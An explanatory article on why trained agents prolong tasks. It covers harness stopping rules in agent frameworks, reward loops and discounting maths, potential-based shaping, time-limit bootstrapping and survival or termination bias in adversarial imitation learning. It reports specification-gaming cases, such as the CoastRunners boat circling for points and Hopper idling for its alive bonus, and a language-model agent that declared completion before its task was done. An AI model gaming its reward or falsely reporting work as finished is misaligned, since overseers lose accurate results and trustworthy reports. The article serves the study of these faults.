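# Why trained agents sometimes prolong tasks instead of finishing them

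## What does it mean for an agent to prolong a task?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Most tasks given to these agents have an end, such as when a robot puts a cup on a shelf or a research assistant hands over its answer. Agents sometimes prolong a task by carrying on when they could end it, for example by circling, searching again or re-checking work that was already right. This problem has long been known in games and robots, and has since appeared in language-model agents, which pair a large language model with tools such as a search engine or a code editor and let it take many actions on its own.

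*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) describes a clear case. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, a question that takes two facts to answer and a search tool they had deliberately broken, so that every query returned a paragraph about something else. The model described each result as irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled from memory a fact it needed, that someone named Barlow is in a band. But it kept querying the broken tool until it reached its limit of eight actions, and never answered. In a second run on the same question, the researchers removed the search tool after five useless results in a row, and the model answered correctly.

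This example was chosen partly for its ending, but the behaviour was not rare. On 284 questions, the model judged five results in a row useless. When allowed to continue, it ran out of actions on 282 of them. When made to answer after those five results instead, it got 114 right. In fairness, the prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that a missing answer would count as wrong.

### The basic vocabulary

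In the same task, the agent can search for an article, look up a keyword in the open article, or submit an answer. A *step* is one action together with the environment's response; for a language-model agent, that usually means one tool call or one message. An *episode* is one attempt at the question, and the *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent observed and did during it. Submitting an answer leads to a *terminal state*, which ends the episode and after which the agent can earn no more reward. The *budget* is an external limit, here eight actions including the final answer, that ends the episode even if the work is unfinished.

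The *policy* chooses each action by assigning a probability to every possible next action, based on everything the agent has observed so far. One of these is the *finish action*, which must be chosen at some step for the agent to give an answer. If a policy gives the finish action a probability of 5 per cent at every step, about 66 per cent (0.95⁸) of its episodes will use up all eight actions without an answer, even if the agent had the answer from the start.

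Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Say a correct answer earns 1 and nothing else earns anything. With γ = 1, an agent that answers correctly at the third step and one that answers correctly at the eighth both have a return of 1, so the reward gives training no grounds for preferring the quicker one. With γ = 0.9 the returns are 0.81 and 0.48. A *step penalty* has a similar effect: charge 0.05 for each search or lookup, put γ back to 1, and the returns become 0.90 and 0.65. (Zhang and colleagues tried exactly that price, though only as a sentence in the prompt, not as a reward in training.)

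Designers also choose what to reward. An *outcome reward* is given once, for the final result, while a *process reward* is given for intermediate steps, such as a useful tool call. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, a method for training search agents, point out that an outcome reward encourages searching, because searching often helps, but gives no information about whether a given search was needed.

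### What ends a language-model agent's run

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a *harness*, ordinary software that runs a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search query. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until something stops it. *VReAct* (2026), a proposal for building verification into such agents, describes an agent that "continues until it decides it has finished".

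The harness needs some way to recognise that decision. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines seventeen widely used agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses. It looks at how the loop in each framework determines whether to continue, and where the signal comes from.

| What normally ends the loop | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| The model replies in plain text, with no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph (its ready-made agent), Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
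| The model calls a dedicated finish tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) |
| The model writes an agreed phrase that marks the task as done | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| The model signals completion in a form the documentation leaves open | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| The framework's own logic stops it, through a stop event, a condition or a step count | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
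| Unclear: the documentation gives a step limit but no rule for normal completion | CrewAI |

In thirteen of the seventeen frameworks, normal completion depends on something the model generates. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage, not at random, so the figure does not estimate the proportion across the field, and defaults change. They found the same pattern in the source code of five more systems that ship inside products, including the home-automation program Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands. All five check whether the model has made a tool call.

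Many harnesses set a hard limit on steps in case the model doesn't signal that it has finished. Vercel's default is 20 steps, Home Assistant's is 10 and OpenHands allows 500. The limit eventually stops a runaway episode, but it applies whether or not the work is done, and an agent with a 500-step limit can still waste many steps.

So the model largely decides when a run ends, because the harness usually accepts its decision without checking it. Under the most common rule, the loop continues after every tool call and stops after any plain message, whether or not the message mentions being finished. A model with a habit of making one more check therefore keeps its own loop running. The lack of checking also allows the opposite fault, an *early stop*, in which a model declares completion before the task is done. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, a model repairing a customer's mobile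 connection called its finish tool at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required 200, and the loop stopped. The basic loop also has no separate exit for failure. *VReAct* notes that an agent that cannot make progress keeps emitting actions instead of reporting the problem.

Training strongly affects how long an episode lasts because, in most of these systems, no outside process checks whether the goal has been reached. An episode ends on time only if the policy assigns enough probability to stopping at the right moment, and training shapes those probabilities.

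### Four kinds of prolonging

"Prolonging a task" covers behaviours that look alike from a distance and have little else in common.

An agent may prolong a task to collect reward in a loop. This requires a reward that the agent can earn repeatedly without ending the episode. The standard example is a boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the race. If the return for staying in the loop is higher than the return for finishing, the fault lies in the reward, and the learning algorithm may have worked correctly.

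An agent can also prolong a task by continuing to act after completing it, even though the extra steps may earn no reward. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that switches on a lamp as instructed, then keeps wandering through the house. The paper introduces a test set in simulated homes, where the agent sees only what its own camera shows. Its only way to finish an episode is to report on the state of the task. If it never reports, the episode runs until it reaches the step budget or a limit on invalid actions. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes. In 201 of those 399, it exhausted its budget without reporting, and most of its actions after reaching the goal were navigation. The simulator didn't confirm whether actions had worked, so the model may have failed to recognise that it had reached the goal.

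When a task counts as complete depends on what one measures. Chen and colleagues look at the state of the simulated world. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for locating failures in agents' trajectories, formally defines a "termination miss" more narrowly, as continuing to reason or call tools after producing a final answer. By that definition, the wandering robot's behavior is not a termination miss, because it never gave an answer. Tang and colleagues set the point earlier, counting a search as redundant once the agent has retrieved enough evidence to answer, whether or not it has answered. Rates of "not stopping" from different studies are therefore hard to compare without checking which definition each study used.

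The broken search tool is an example of another kind of prolonging, persisting with a hopeless approach. Here the work is unfinished and the current method will not finish it. Sometimes the agent simply repeats itself. Bi and colleagues call this a "step loop", in which a group of consecutive steps repeats the group before it with no observable progress. But an agent can also persist by rewording its query each time, and a detector that looks only for repeated actions would miss that. Hopelessness is also much easier to see afterwards than at the time. In other versions of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the search tool recover after one, two or three failures. An agent that gave up at the first useless result would have missed the evidence that was about to arrive, so a single bad result is weak evidence that an approach is hopeless. The Barlow run looked unreasonable because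 the unbroken series of failures was so long and an answer was within reach.

An agent that talks with a user can prolong a task by keeping the conversation going. After solving a customer's problem, an assistant can close the conversation, or it can ask a new question or offer more help, and the customer will often reply. The stopping rules in the table do little to prevent this, because a plain message ends the harness's loop by handing the turn to the user, whose reply starts the loop again. For this behaviour, the relevant episode is the whole conversation, and the extra turns also use up the user's time.

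Keeping the four apart matters because a fix for one may not work for the others. Removing a repeatable reward stops an agent from circling for points, but it doesn't help an agent that cannot tell that the lamp is on, or one that labels its search results useless and queries again anyway.

### Behaviour, not motive

A *late stop* means continuing after the work is done or after further work has stopped being worth its cost, so a long episode is not necessarily a fault. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define over-searching as additional searching whose cost is out of proportion to what it adds in correctness. By that definition, an agent can over-search while its accuracy is still rising, if the cost rises faster. They also accept that no universal threshold exists: a casual chat favours stopping early, a medical diagnosis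 can justify a longer search, and legal research demands such exhaustive coverage that the idea of too much searching starts to lose its meaning. Whether the work is done is a matter of fact, but whether another search is worthwhile depends on who pays for it and on the consequences of a wrong answer.

The word "prolong" describes a trajectory and does not imply that an agent wants to continue. Even the mildest explanation, that the agent continues because it expects to do better that way, needs its own evidence, and for at least one model the evidence points against it. Zhang and colleagues asked several models, at each decision point, to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. They asked on a separate copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect the run. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave estimates that favoured answering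 at once at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Such self-reports are weak evidence about what goes on inside a model, but they are enough to show that a model can keep searching without expecting the search to improve its chances. Chen and colleagues likewise claim only to describe outward behaviour. Whether any agent prolongs a task to keep itself running is a separate empirical question that the length of an episode cannot settle.

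## When does a hand-written reward make never finishing the best choice?

Whether an agent earns a higher return by circling for points or by finishing depends on a few quantities the designer sets, and a short calculation shows the values at which the better choice changes.

### A loop against a completion bonus

Suppose an agent has two choices at every step. It can finish, which pays a bonus R and ends the episode, or it can go round a loop, which pays c and brings it back to the same choice. Finishing now returns R. Looping once and then finishing returns c + γR, because the bonus arrives one step later and the discount factor γ shrinks it once. One step of delay therefore pays when

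c + γR > R, which rearranges to R < c/(1 − γ).

The quantity on the right is also the return from looping forever, c + γc + γ²c + …, so the comparison is between the bonus and that return.

If one lap pays, so does the next, because the agent is back where it started. An agent that goes round k times before finishing has a return of

(1 − γᵏ) · c/(1 − γ) + γᵏ · R.

The return is a weighted average of the value of looping forever, c/(1 − γ), and the finishing bonus, R, with more weight on the loop after every lap. If R is below c/(1 − γ), each extra lap raises the return, so the best policy never finishes. If R is above it, each lap lowers the return, so the best policy finishes at once.

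With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100, so never finishing is the best choice for any bonus below 100. For example, if the designer gives 1 point per step and 50 for completion, the agent earns 50 by finishing at once, 54.8 by looping ten times first, and 100 by never finishing. The threshold rises quickly with γ, from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ so that the agent plans further ahead can therefore push the threshold above a bonus that used to exceed it, even if the rewards stay the same.

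In real tasks, the loop may give reward only occasionally, but this barely changes the threshold, which is about 96 if the loop gives 10 points on every tenth step. The distance to the finish matters more. If the agent needs 100 steps to finish and earns nothing on the way, discounting leaves only 37 per cent of the bonus, so the bonus must exceed 270 to beat a loop the agent can start immediately.

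Without discounting (γ = 1), the threshold disappears. If time is unlimited, a loop with any positive reward per step eventually accumulates more than any finishing bonus. Most episodes have a step limit, though, so suppose the agent has T steps and can still finish on the last one. Finishing at step t returns c(t − 1) + R, which rises with t whatever the value of R. The best policy is therefore to loop for T − 1 steps and then finish, and a larger bonus doesn't make the agent finish sooner. With c = 1, a limit of 100 steps and a bonus of a million, finishing at once returns 1,000,000 and finishing at the last step returns 1,000,099.

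That result assumes that the agent can be sure of finishing on its last step. If each step of delay has a probability p of ending the episode before the agent can finish, waiting is better only when R is below c/p. The risk then has the same effect as discounting, and a 1 per cent risk per step restores the threshold of 100.

The agent also has to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy problem in which it is best to wait until the last moment. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it is stuck in a trap that gives a reward of -1 per step. An agent that observes the remaining time can learn to stay put until the final step and then jump, but one that doesn't can do no better than never jumping, for a return of 0.

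### A constant added to every step

An agent doesn't need a physical loop to gain from delay. Any positive reward that arrives on every step has the same effect. If a designer adds a constant b to each step of an episode that lasts T steps, the return changes by

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or simply bT when γ = 1. In a task that never ends, this shift is b/(1 − γ) for every policy, so it cannot change which one is best. In a task with an ending, T depends on what the agent does, and longer episodes collect more of the constant.

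Adding a positive reward to every step can easily make a slow policy score higher than a quick one. In a maze with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a reward of 10 for reaching the exit, a policy that gets out in 5 steps has a return of 9.6, and one that wanders and gets out in 50 has a return of 6.1. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the quick policy's return by 4.9 to 14.5 and the slow policy's by 39.5 to 45.6, so the slow policy now has the higher return. This tendency to keep the episode going because every step earns positive reward is called *survival bias*.

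De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, observe that adding a large enough constant to the reward favours prolonging the episode, while subtracting such a constant favours ending it as fast as possible. The quickest ending may be a crash, so a designer who overcorrects for survival bias can get an agent that fails quickly.

Such a constant can arise without anyone choosing it. De Asis and colleagues studied *reward centering*, which subtracts the average reward from every reward to make learning more efficient. It works in tasks that never end, but it can change the best policy in tasks with endings. A reward learned from demonstrations can also contain such an offset.

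Their correction treats the terminal state as an endless loop with zero reward and keeps applying the shift there. In practice, this changes only the last step of the episode, which receives a shift of b/(1 − γ) instead of b. Every episode then gains the same discounted total, however long it lasts. For b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the final step receives 100, which is also the threshold for the completion bonus. At exactly that value, the per-step constant gives the agent no reason to delay or hurry, so its best choice depends only on the original rewards.

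### What agents did with such rewards

The boat that circled for points was in a racing game called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

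The post doesn't give the points per target or the discount factor, so the inequality can't be checked exactly. But it reports that circling scored more than was possible by completing the course normally. This is stronger evidence of a faulty reward than the comparison with people, because they were presumably trying to win the race.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a much earlier case, in which an agent was supposed to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded driving towards the goal but did not penalise driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned reward on the part of each circle that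 headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest, so every lap increased its total reward.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each ordinary move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting. Adding 3 for every move toward the goal makes a forward move worth 2, while a backward move is still worth -1. Moving forward and back then gains 1 per round trip. Without a step limit, repeating this eventually gains more than any finite goal reward.

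Some agents stall without having found the best policy for their reward. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for travelling forward and an "alive" bonus for each step it hasn't fallen. With γ = 1 and a limit of 300 steps, the agent consistently learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. Another agent, with the same reward but with the remaining time added to its input, learned to jump forward and achieved a much higher return, so standing still was not the best choice. The alive bonus gave the first agent steady reward when it failed to learn anything better, so lowering the bonus would have fixed only part of the problem.

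A loop can be the best choice even when it gives no reward. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that in the Atari games *Pitfall* and *Tennis*, random exploration brings much more negative reward than positive, and agents learn to do nothing. This fits the inequality with c = 0, since doing nothing has a higher return than any attempt whose expected return is below zero. The agent's expectation may be wrong because it comes from early, unskilled attempts, but an agent that has stopped trying collects little evidence to correct it.

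Reward that grows with time is appropriate in a game of endurance, where lasting longer is good play, but it causes problems in a task that should end. The same paper describes two endurance games, *Atlantis* and *Enduro*, in which successful agents never die and their score rises roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Raising the limit from 5 minutes to 30 multiplies the score by about six.

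### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded movement towards the goal because an agent that gets no reward until it arrives may explore for a very long time before it learns anything. Adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent is called *reward shaping*. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best.

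The designer first gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising the state is, for example by its closeness to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. In Klassen's row of positions, suppose the potential rises by 3 per position. A forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore loses 2, as it did before shaping.

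The general argument works by cancellation. Each state that the agent passes through contributes its potential twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. After discounting, the two contributions are equal and cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works through the sum for an episode of N steps and finds that only the two ends survive:

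shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the final term is zero, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A potential that is a poor guide to progress can slow learning, but it still cannot make a loop the best policy unless the loop was already the best.

With γ = 1, a cycle earns nothing from potential-based shaping, because the agent returns to the potential it started from. People often summarise the theorem this way, but Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the claim needs more care when γ is below 1. Individual moves in a cycle can then earn positive shaping reward, although the theorem rules out any gain in overall return from looping.

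Suppose a shaping reward uses minus the distance to the goal as its potential, and an agent idles at a distance of 10 with γ = 0.99. Each idle step earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 over an endless episode. An agent that drives to the goal, where the potential is 0, also collects a discounted total of 10 from shaping. Shaping therefore gives idling no advantage, and the original reward for reaching the goal still determines which is better.

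The guarantee for potential-based reward shaping covers the best policy, not how an agent behaves partway through training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that negative potentials can reward small moves in the wrong direction. An agent might follow those rewards for a while before it learns the long-run consequences.

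### The potential at the end of an episode

The final term, γᴺΦ(s_N), does not cancel, because the agent never leaves the last state. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first ending therefore has the higher shaped reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is 0.

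The fix is to set the potential to zero at the state where the episode stops. Setting the shaping *reward* to zero on the last move, as Grześ had earlier proposed, doesn't work, because the states just before the endings can have different potentials, which can distort the choice in the same way.

A negative potential at the final state can lead an agent to prolong its task. It acts as a penalty for finishing, and the factor γᴺ makes the penalty smaller the longer the agent waits. Adding a positive constant b to the reward at every step has this effect. Müller and Kudenko note that a constant reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential. To add b per step, the potential must be −b/(1 − γ) in every state, including the last. Setting it to zero at the last state adds b/(1 − γ) to the reward for the final move, which is the correction that De Asis and colleagues use. The constant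 therefore causes survival bias when the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the CoastRunners loop to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This explains why the boat gained by hitting the same targets repeatedly, but making the shaping potential-based would only have been part of the fix. Potential-based shaping preserves whatever the original reward favours, and OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing. If the targets had been the only source of reward, replacing their rewards with potential differences, with the potential set to zero at the end, would have given every policy the same return. The designers would still have needed to add a reward for crossing the finish line. Müller and Kudenko make the general point that the incentive to reach a goal has to come from the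 original reward, because shaping cannot create it.

Potential-based shaping remains in use. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses models that interpret images and text, and improves the potential throughout training. The guarantee still holds when the potential changes, as long as the shaping reward for each step is calculated from the old state's potential when the agent left it and the new state's potential when the agent arrived, and the terminal potential is zero.

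Other designers penalise loops directly. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, subtracts reward when the agent visits the same tile more than three times in an episode, and subtracts more after five visits. It also penalises repetitive patterns in the last 20 actions and gives a small bonus for breaking out of one. An agent could in principle earn that bonus repeatedly by falling into a pattern and breaking out of it, so the penalties have to outweigh the bonus. Penalties on revisiting also punish legitimate backtracking, a problem that potential-based shaping avoids.

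### When a cut-off is not an ending

Training software also stops episodes for convenience, before they reach a terminal state. A simulated robot may still be walking well at step 1,000 when the program resets it to give it experience from a new starting position. Whether the learning algorithm treats that cut-off as a terminal state affects what the agent learns about the value of continuing.

Many algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm shifts v(s) towards r + γv(s′). Using one estimate to improve another is called *bootstrapping*. If the episode really ends at s′, no further reward can follow, so the algorithm shifts v(s) towards r alone.

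Pardo and colleagues describe the common mistake of using r alone as the target at time limits as well. The algorithm then learns to expect no reward after the cut-off, although the agent could have collected more. The same state may occur in the middle of another episode, where it receives the full target. If the agent's input doesn't include the time, it cannot tell the two situations apart, and the state's value estimate settles at a rough average of the conflicting targets.

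An algorithm that treats time-limit cut-offs as endings can greatly underestimate the value of continuing. For an agent that earns 1 per step by staying in one state, with γ = 0.99, the true value of staying is 100. If the software cuts the episode off every 200 steps, one update in 200 leaves out future reward. The estimate then satisfies v = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × v, which gives about 67, a third below the true value.

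The fix is to keep bootstrapping when only the time limit stopped the episode, so that the target remains r + γv(s′). Pardo and colleagues tested this on Hopper by training with 200-step episodes and then letting the robot continue for up to a million steps. Across 40 training runs, the standard agent's longest evaluation lasted 7,238 steps. The corrected agent reached the million-step limit, more than two hours of simulated hopping, 7 times. In a second task, pushing a cube to a series of targets, the most targets reached in a single episode rose from 21 to 36. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from the fix, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots that reach the time limit more readily.

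For a task that should end, the same fix can expose a bad reward. In the example with one state, a completion bonus of 80 is more than the mistaken estimate of 67 but less than the true value of 100. After an engineer corrects the time-limit code, an agent that used to finish could therefore start looping, because the bonus was always too small. With negative rewards, the error instead makes running down the clock look better than it is, because treating a cut-off as an ending leaves out the penalties that would follow.

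When a time limit is part of the task, the agent should not count rewards beyond it. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move subtracts 1 from the reward and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that was not given the remaining time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time, and lost reward on useless moves. One that was given it stayed put in those cases. On Hopper, with a real limit of 300 steps, the agent given the remaining time threw itself forward at the end to gain distance, which is sensible if the task ends there but disastrous for a robot that has to keep walking.

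For reward shaping, Grześ, and later Müller and Kudenko, require the potential to be zero at time cut-offs as well as at natural endings. This is correct when the return stops at the cut-off. If the algorithm instead bootstraps through the cut-off, the estimated value of the next state already has that state's potential subtracted, which cancels the potential added by the shaping reward. Setting the potential to zero in that case would bring back the bias that the rule was meant to remove.

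Researchers also disagree about how long the time limit should be. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* argues that games should ideally have no limit, because a limit leaves many successful agents with nearly the same score. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for 30 minutes, partly because an agent in *Kangaroo* can circle forever. A limit stops such an agent from wasting more computing time, but it doesn't change the reward. If delaying earned more reward before, an agent that can observe the time remaining still does best by finishing at the last possible step.

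## What goes wrong when the reward is learned from demonstrations?

Showing an agent what to do is often easier than writing a reward for it. Imitation learning trains agents on recordings of an expert, and one popular family of methods learns a reward from the recordings, then trains the agent on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The formula that produces the reward can include a per-step bonus even though nobody sets one.

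### How a score becomes a reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains the agent's policy and a second network, the *discriminator*, against each other. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the step came from the expert rather than the agent. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to take steps that receive a higher D. If the agent matches the expert exactly, the discriminator can do no better than output D = 0.5 everywhere.

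The designer still has to turn D into a reward. In the best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a common choice is −log(1 − D), which is 0 at D = 0 and rises without limit as D approaches 1. Another is log D, which is 0 at D = 1 and falls without limit as D approaches 0. Both give more reward for more expert-like steps, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive.

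In a task with an ending, the sign of the reward can matter more than the discriminator's score, D. Most implementations count everything after the terminal state as zero. The reward −log(1 − D) is positive, so the agent gains by staying in the episode, whereas log D is negative, so it gains by leaving. If D stays at 0.5, the agent receives +0.69 per step with the first formula and −0.69 with the second.

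### A detour that beats the expert

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a task with three states. The agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. An agent that makes one detour goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

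The best possible discriminator divides the expert's frequency for each step by the sum of the expert's and the agent's frequencies. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both cases, so D = 0.5. The move to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D = 0 for that step. With natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of 0.693, 1.099 and 0, and with γ = 0.99 the returns are:

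expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

one detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The discriminator classified the backward step correctly, but the step's reward was zero rather than negative, so the agent could go back without penalty and collect the reward for the forward step again. The bicycle that circled its starting point had the same kind of reward. Going back and forth forever would give a return of 34.8.

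Further training of the discriminator is unlikely to fix this. As the agent loops more, the move to the goal becomes rarer among its steps, so D for that move rises towards 1 and its reward grows. But the forward step still makes up half of the agent's steps and still earns 0.693. To beat endless looping, the final move would need a reward of about 34.5, which means the discriminator would have to assign a probability of about one in 10¹⁵ that the move came from the agent.

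Using log D as the reward creates the opposite bias, in favour of ending the episode early. An agent that perfectly copies a 100-step demonstration has D = 0.5 throughout and a return of −43.9. Crashing on the first step gives a higher return unless D for that step is below about 10⁻¹⁹. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls this *termination bias*, the counterpart of survival bias. The paper also shows that even with an ideal discriminator, which gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and nothing for any other, looping is at least as good as finishing once the discount factor γ reaches 0.618, and in practice γ is nearly always higher.

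### A learned reward for the time after the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues trace both biases to the zero reward assigned after the terminal state. They fix this by adding an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. They append this state to both the expert's and the agent's recordings and mark it with an extra input. The discriminator scores it like any other state. If the absorbing state earns r per step, ending the episode adds γr/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last action.

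In the three-state task, both the expert and the agent reach the absorbing state, so suppose it scores D = 0.5 and earns 0.693 per step. If the other scores stay the same, the expert's return becomes 69.7, the detour's becomes 69.0, and endless looping stays at 34.8. The expert's route now has the highest return. This is the same correction De Asis and colleagues use for a constant offset, except that its size is learned here.

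*LS-IQ* (2023) directly calculates the value of the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode as r/(1 − γ), a shortcut that Kostrikov and colleagues had tried earlier and found much less stable. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), another widely used method, leaves the absorbing state out of its training data and so cannot learn a reward for that state.

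Kostrikov and colleagues also measured how well an agent can do from the reward's sign alone. They trained Hopper, the one-legged robot with an alive bonus, using a discriminator that had never been trained and output 0.5 for every step. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. In tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the full method learned quickly. That comparison may not show the effect of the repair alone, though, because the paper's listing of the algorithm also uses a reward that can take either sign.

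### Endings that are not successes

The robot-arm tasks had one ending that mattered, but three of the five small grid worlds that Jena and colleagues used can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it skipped the red one, and DistShift ends if the agent touches lava. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the trained agents succeeded.

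| Reward | Empty room | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every task. With the negative reward and an untrained discriminator, the agent solved the empty room perfectly, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor, the same agent headed for the nearest door, which should be red a quarter of the time.

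The learned absorbing-state reward did worst where the agent could choose between endings. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so the agent receives the same reward after opening the wrong door as after opening the right one. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.5, that later reward is about 69, while an agent that opens the wrong door loses only the reward for one expert-like step, about 0.7. A discriminator can still learn the difference from that last step, but the signal is weak.

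The formula in the last row did best. Its reward is positive when D is above 0.5, negative when D is below 0.5, and zero when the agent matches the expert, so a perfect imitator has no reason to prolong or end the episode. Early in training, however, most rewards are negative because an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with AIRL, which uses this formula, commonly learn to end episodes early. Jena and colleagues had 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each, which is a lot for such small tasks, and tested only three training runs per method. Their own version of the absorbing-state method learned only from new experience, whereas the original reuses old experience.

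Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a similar weakness in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. In the standard game, where crashing also ends the episode, GAIL landed as well as the human demonstrator. When only a successful landing ended the episode, GAIL's average score fell to −7, against 254 for the human. Adding an absorbing state raised GAIL's average to 110, but with a standard deviation of 119.

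In another version, only the time limit ended the episode, and the GAIL agent landed from some starting positions but hovered at the goal from others. The paper calls this survival bias, but hovering didn't prolong the episode, since landing wouldn't have ended it. A more direct explanation is that the learned reward for switching the engines off on the ground was only slightly higher than for other actions. The paper's method multiplies the reward by a measure of how close each step is to the demonstrations, which widened that gap and produced reliable landings. Its reward is still never negative, and during training its agents still switched between landing and partly hovering.

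### Tests for the bias, and the case for fixed-length episodes

An algorithm can score well on a single task without learning from the expert if it has a bias that suits the task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, therefore includes two tests that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or leave for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert stays, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert leaves. An algorithm that learns from the demonstrations should pass both tests.

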